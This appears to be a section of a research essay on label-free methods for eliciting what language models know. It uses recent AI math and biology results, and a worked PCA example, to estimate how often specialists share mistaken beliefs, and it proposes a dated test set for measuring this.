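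Estimating how often specialists are wrong requires more than one famous case. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides a starting point, a fixed list of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. An AI model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and four other models resolved none. Larger budgets and repeated attempts brought Astra's total to five.

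Two of the five results contradicted what the people who posed the problem expected. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of size $n$ must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and Astra showed that no fixed fraction works. In problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it was very nearly two-colourable. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the pieces are close enough to two-colourable.

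The other three results were proofs. One of them confirmed Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. People already had the right answer and lacked only the proof, so the problem was neither an unanswered question nor a shared mistake.

The share here is two out of five, but with so few results the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. Adamczewski and Bloom also report what the people who posed the problems thought, not how confident other specialists were. The problems that an AI solves first are also unlikely to be typical. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the remarks on the unit distance conjecture, suggests that some well-known problems stay open because the people working on them are attached to a wrong belief about the answer. A model that spends time on the answer they think unlikely will solve these problems early. Problem 74 fits this explanation, since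 Astra disproved it in all six attempts, once for only $47, but Problem 126 doesn't, because Astra proved it in all four attempts.

The list is also biased in the opposite direction, because it contains only questions that mathematicians regard as open and leaves out any they wrongly consider settled.

OpenAI's October release is much larger and harder to sort. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results are formalised in Lean. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*,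 a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification.

The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Checking the proofs will show which answers are right, but to sort the questions into the two cases we also need to know what specialists expected beforehand. OpenAI released proofs, some summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of computing costs, none of which records those expectations. Older papers can supply some of them, since mathematicians often write down which answer they believe.

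| Question | What people expected | Result | Kind of question before the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Most specialists believed it | Disproved | Close to a shared mistake |
| Erdős problem 1 | Erdős conjectured it | Disproved | Possibly a shared mistake |
| Erdős problem 74 | Its posers suspected it was true | Disproved | Possibly a shared mistake |
| Erdős problem 548 | Its posers conjectured it | Proved | People were right but had no proof |
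| Erdős problems 126 and 571 | Erdős asked for a proof of one and whether the other was true | Proved | Uncertain, though nobody seems to have expected the opposite |
| The October manuscripts | No record in one place | Verified only in part | Mostly impossible to sort yet |

All of these results show AI systems outperforming people, which is not quite the same as a model knowing something that people don't. Astra worked for 5 to 19 hours on each disproof of problem 74, whereas CCS uses activations from a single pass over a short text. Before that work, Astra's activations on "Is this conjecture true? Yes" may well have contained only the experts' expectation. If so, no label-free method could have found the right answer in them.

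### Whether any human already knew

Showing that nobody had the answer to a question can be difficult, as a dispute over some enzymes illustrates, even though unanswered questions seem easier to identify because nothing else has to be shown.

In September Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a find that Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short repeated DNA sequences beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists already knew the enzyme that one of these genes encodes, so the claimed discovery was the system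 around it, whose function is still unknown.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then told reporters that he and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes for four years. They had published nothing, but had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

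Both accounts could be true, in which case a few people in Copenhagen had the knowledge and Claude found it independently. That would still be good evidence that an AI can go beyond its training text, but not an example of something no human knew. If the findings reached Claude's training text, Claude may only have recalled them. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because the Copenhagen group's work is unpublished and Anthropic didn't describe its exact prompts.

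Even published work can be hard to rule out as the source of a result. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems. OpenAI said in its press release that these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

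To test label-free methods, we only need answers that were missing from the model's training text, not proof that no human knew them. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, collects problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published or posted online. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. The organisers had the answers, so they could score the systems without waiting for a discovery.

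### The two-feature example when people are usually wrong

The earlier PCA example had people right on 700 of 1,000 questions. In areas where a model outperforms people, the mix may be quite different. Suppose people get 100 questions right and 300 wrong, and have no view on the other 600. Truth again has strength 1 and human belief has strength $s$, and "Yes" is correct for half of the questions in each group.

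The average of $h^2$ is now 0.4, because people have a view on 400 questions, and the average of $th$ is $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$. The matrix becomes

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.2\,s \\ -0.2\,s & 0.4\,s^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For $s = 1.2$ the top principal component is $(0.912,\ -0.411)$, and for $s = 2$ it is $(0.447,\ -0.894)$. The table shows the questions' positions when the true answer is "Yes", so a positive number means a right answer.

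| Questions | $s = 1.2$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 2$, after fixing the sign on the 100 known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that people get right | 0.418 | −1.342 | 1.342 |
| 300 that people get wrong | 1.405 | 2.236 | −2.236 |
| 600 on which people have no view | 0.912 | 0.447 | −0.447 |

At strength 1.2, PCA gets every question right. At strength 2, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong, and the 100 it gets wrong are the ones people can answer. The researcher can check the component's sign only against those 100, so they conclude that it is backwards and flip it. The flip makes the 100 known answers right and the other 900 wrong.

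This happens because the component gives truth and human belief opposite signs. The two features conflict on 300 questions and agree on only 100, so the activations vary most along the direction of truth minus human belief. Subtracting human belief helps on the questions that people get wrong, but it hurts on the known questions, which people get right. If human belief is strong enough, it outweighs the truth on the known questions, so those are the only ones the component gets wrong.

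The switch comes when the 100 known questions land exactly at zero, which requires the component to be proportional to $(s, -1)$. Multiplying gives

$$C\begin{pmatrix} s \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2\,s \\ -0.6\,s^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and this is a multiple of $(s, -1)$ only if $0.6\,s^2 = 1.2$, so $s = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. In the original mix, human belief had to be only 7% stronger than truth to cause errors, compared with 41% here. But the failure here is much larger, and a perfect score on the known questions conceals it.

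Calibrating on easy questions already couldn't separate truth from human belief. With this mix, a good score on those questions also doesn't show that a direction follows truth in the same sense on harder ones.

The researcher could add easy questions to PCA's training set, instead of using them only to check the sign. Once the questions people get right outnumber those they get wrong, the component gives truth and human belief the same sign. With 500 more easy questions and $s = 2$, PCA gets all the unanswered questions right and misses only the 300 shared mistakes. But the extra questions also lower the strength at which PCA starts to get the shared mistakes wrong, from 1.41 to about 1.22. At a strength of 1.3, adding them would turn 300 right answers into wrong ones. The researcher would need to know how strong human belief is and how often people are wrong to decide whether to add them.

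### How publication changes the kind of question

The mix also changes over time. The unit distance conjecture is close to a shared mistake for a model whose training text ends before 20 May 2026, but it is a corrected mistake for a later model, whose training text includes both the disproof and decades of papers supporting the conjecture.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, expects solutions to the 68 problems to enter training text in the same way (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). It can remove any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest. The same filter would work for sorting questions if each one is labelled with the date its answer became public.

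When an AI answers an open question wrongly, people can come to share the same wrong answer. Two of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew depended on a construction from the third, which contained the sign error. OpenAI caught the error within a day. If nobody had, other mathematicians might have built on the result, and the same error would have appeared in many papers in later training text. Krestnikov's small models showed no general preference for the truth over consistent errors of this kind. Corrections don't remove the error from the available text, since OpenAI keeps earlier versions of its manuscripts public.

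Correct answers cause a milder problem. Once people accept an AI's answer, a later model can learn it as something people believe, so agreement between the two models is not independent confirmation.

### A test set to measure the mix

Researchers could measure how common each kind of question is by recording what people believe before the correct answers are established. They would first fix a list of questions, drawn at random from those people might really ask a model. The list should also include some claims that everyone considers settled but someone is about to retest, because lists of open problems omit them.

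For each question, the researchers would ask the model to predict what share of specialists would say "Yes", say "No", or have no view. Asking separately about "no view" distinguishes questions that specialists can't answer from those on which they confidently disagree. The researchers would save the dated prediction with the label-free method's answer. The prediction is useful because a method can pick up only the human beliefs that the model has learned, and it is easy to collect for thousands of questions. A survey of specialists on a smaller sample would show whether the predictions are accurate.

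When an answer arrives, the researchers can sort the question by rules they chose at the start:

| Predicted human answer | Answer that arrives | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% on one side | The other side | Shared mistake |
| At least 80% on one side | The same side | People were right |
| At least half with no view | Either | Unanswered question |
| Anything else | Either | Divided or leaning, counted separately |

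They would then score the label-free method on each group. On the shared mistakes, they would measure how often it gives the human answer. They should also check whether the model can reach the right answer at all, for instance by working on the question for several hours. Without this check, a failure would be weak evidence about the method.

The test would need about 2,000 answered questions to find 100 shared mistakes, if 5% turn out to be shared mistakes. With 200 answered questions it would find about ten, enough to put the true share between 2% and 8% but far too few to evaluate a method. Mathematics alone can't supply enough. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 to get two results that contradicted the people who posed the problems, so at that rate 100 such results would cost about $11 million and require 3,400 conjectures. Only 652 of Erdős's problems were still open when Bloom made his selection.

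Most of the questions would have to come from fields where results are scheduled, such as drug trials and planned replications. A schedule also reduces bias, because the date of the result doesn't depend on whether people were right. In mathematics, an AI may settle the false conjectures first, and an early count would then exaggerate how often specialists are wrong. Some shared mistakes are never discovered, as when someone tampers with a camera and nobody finds out.
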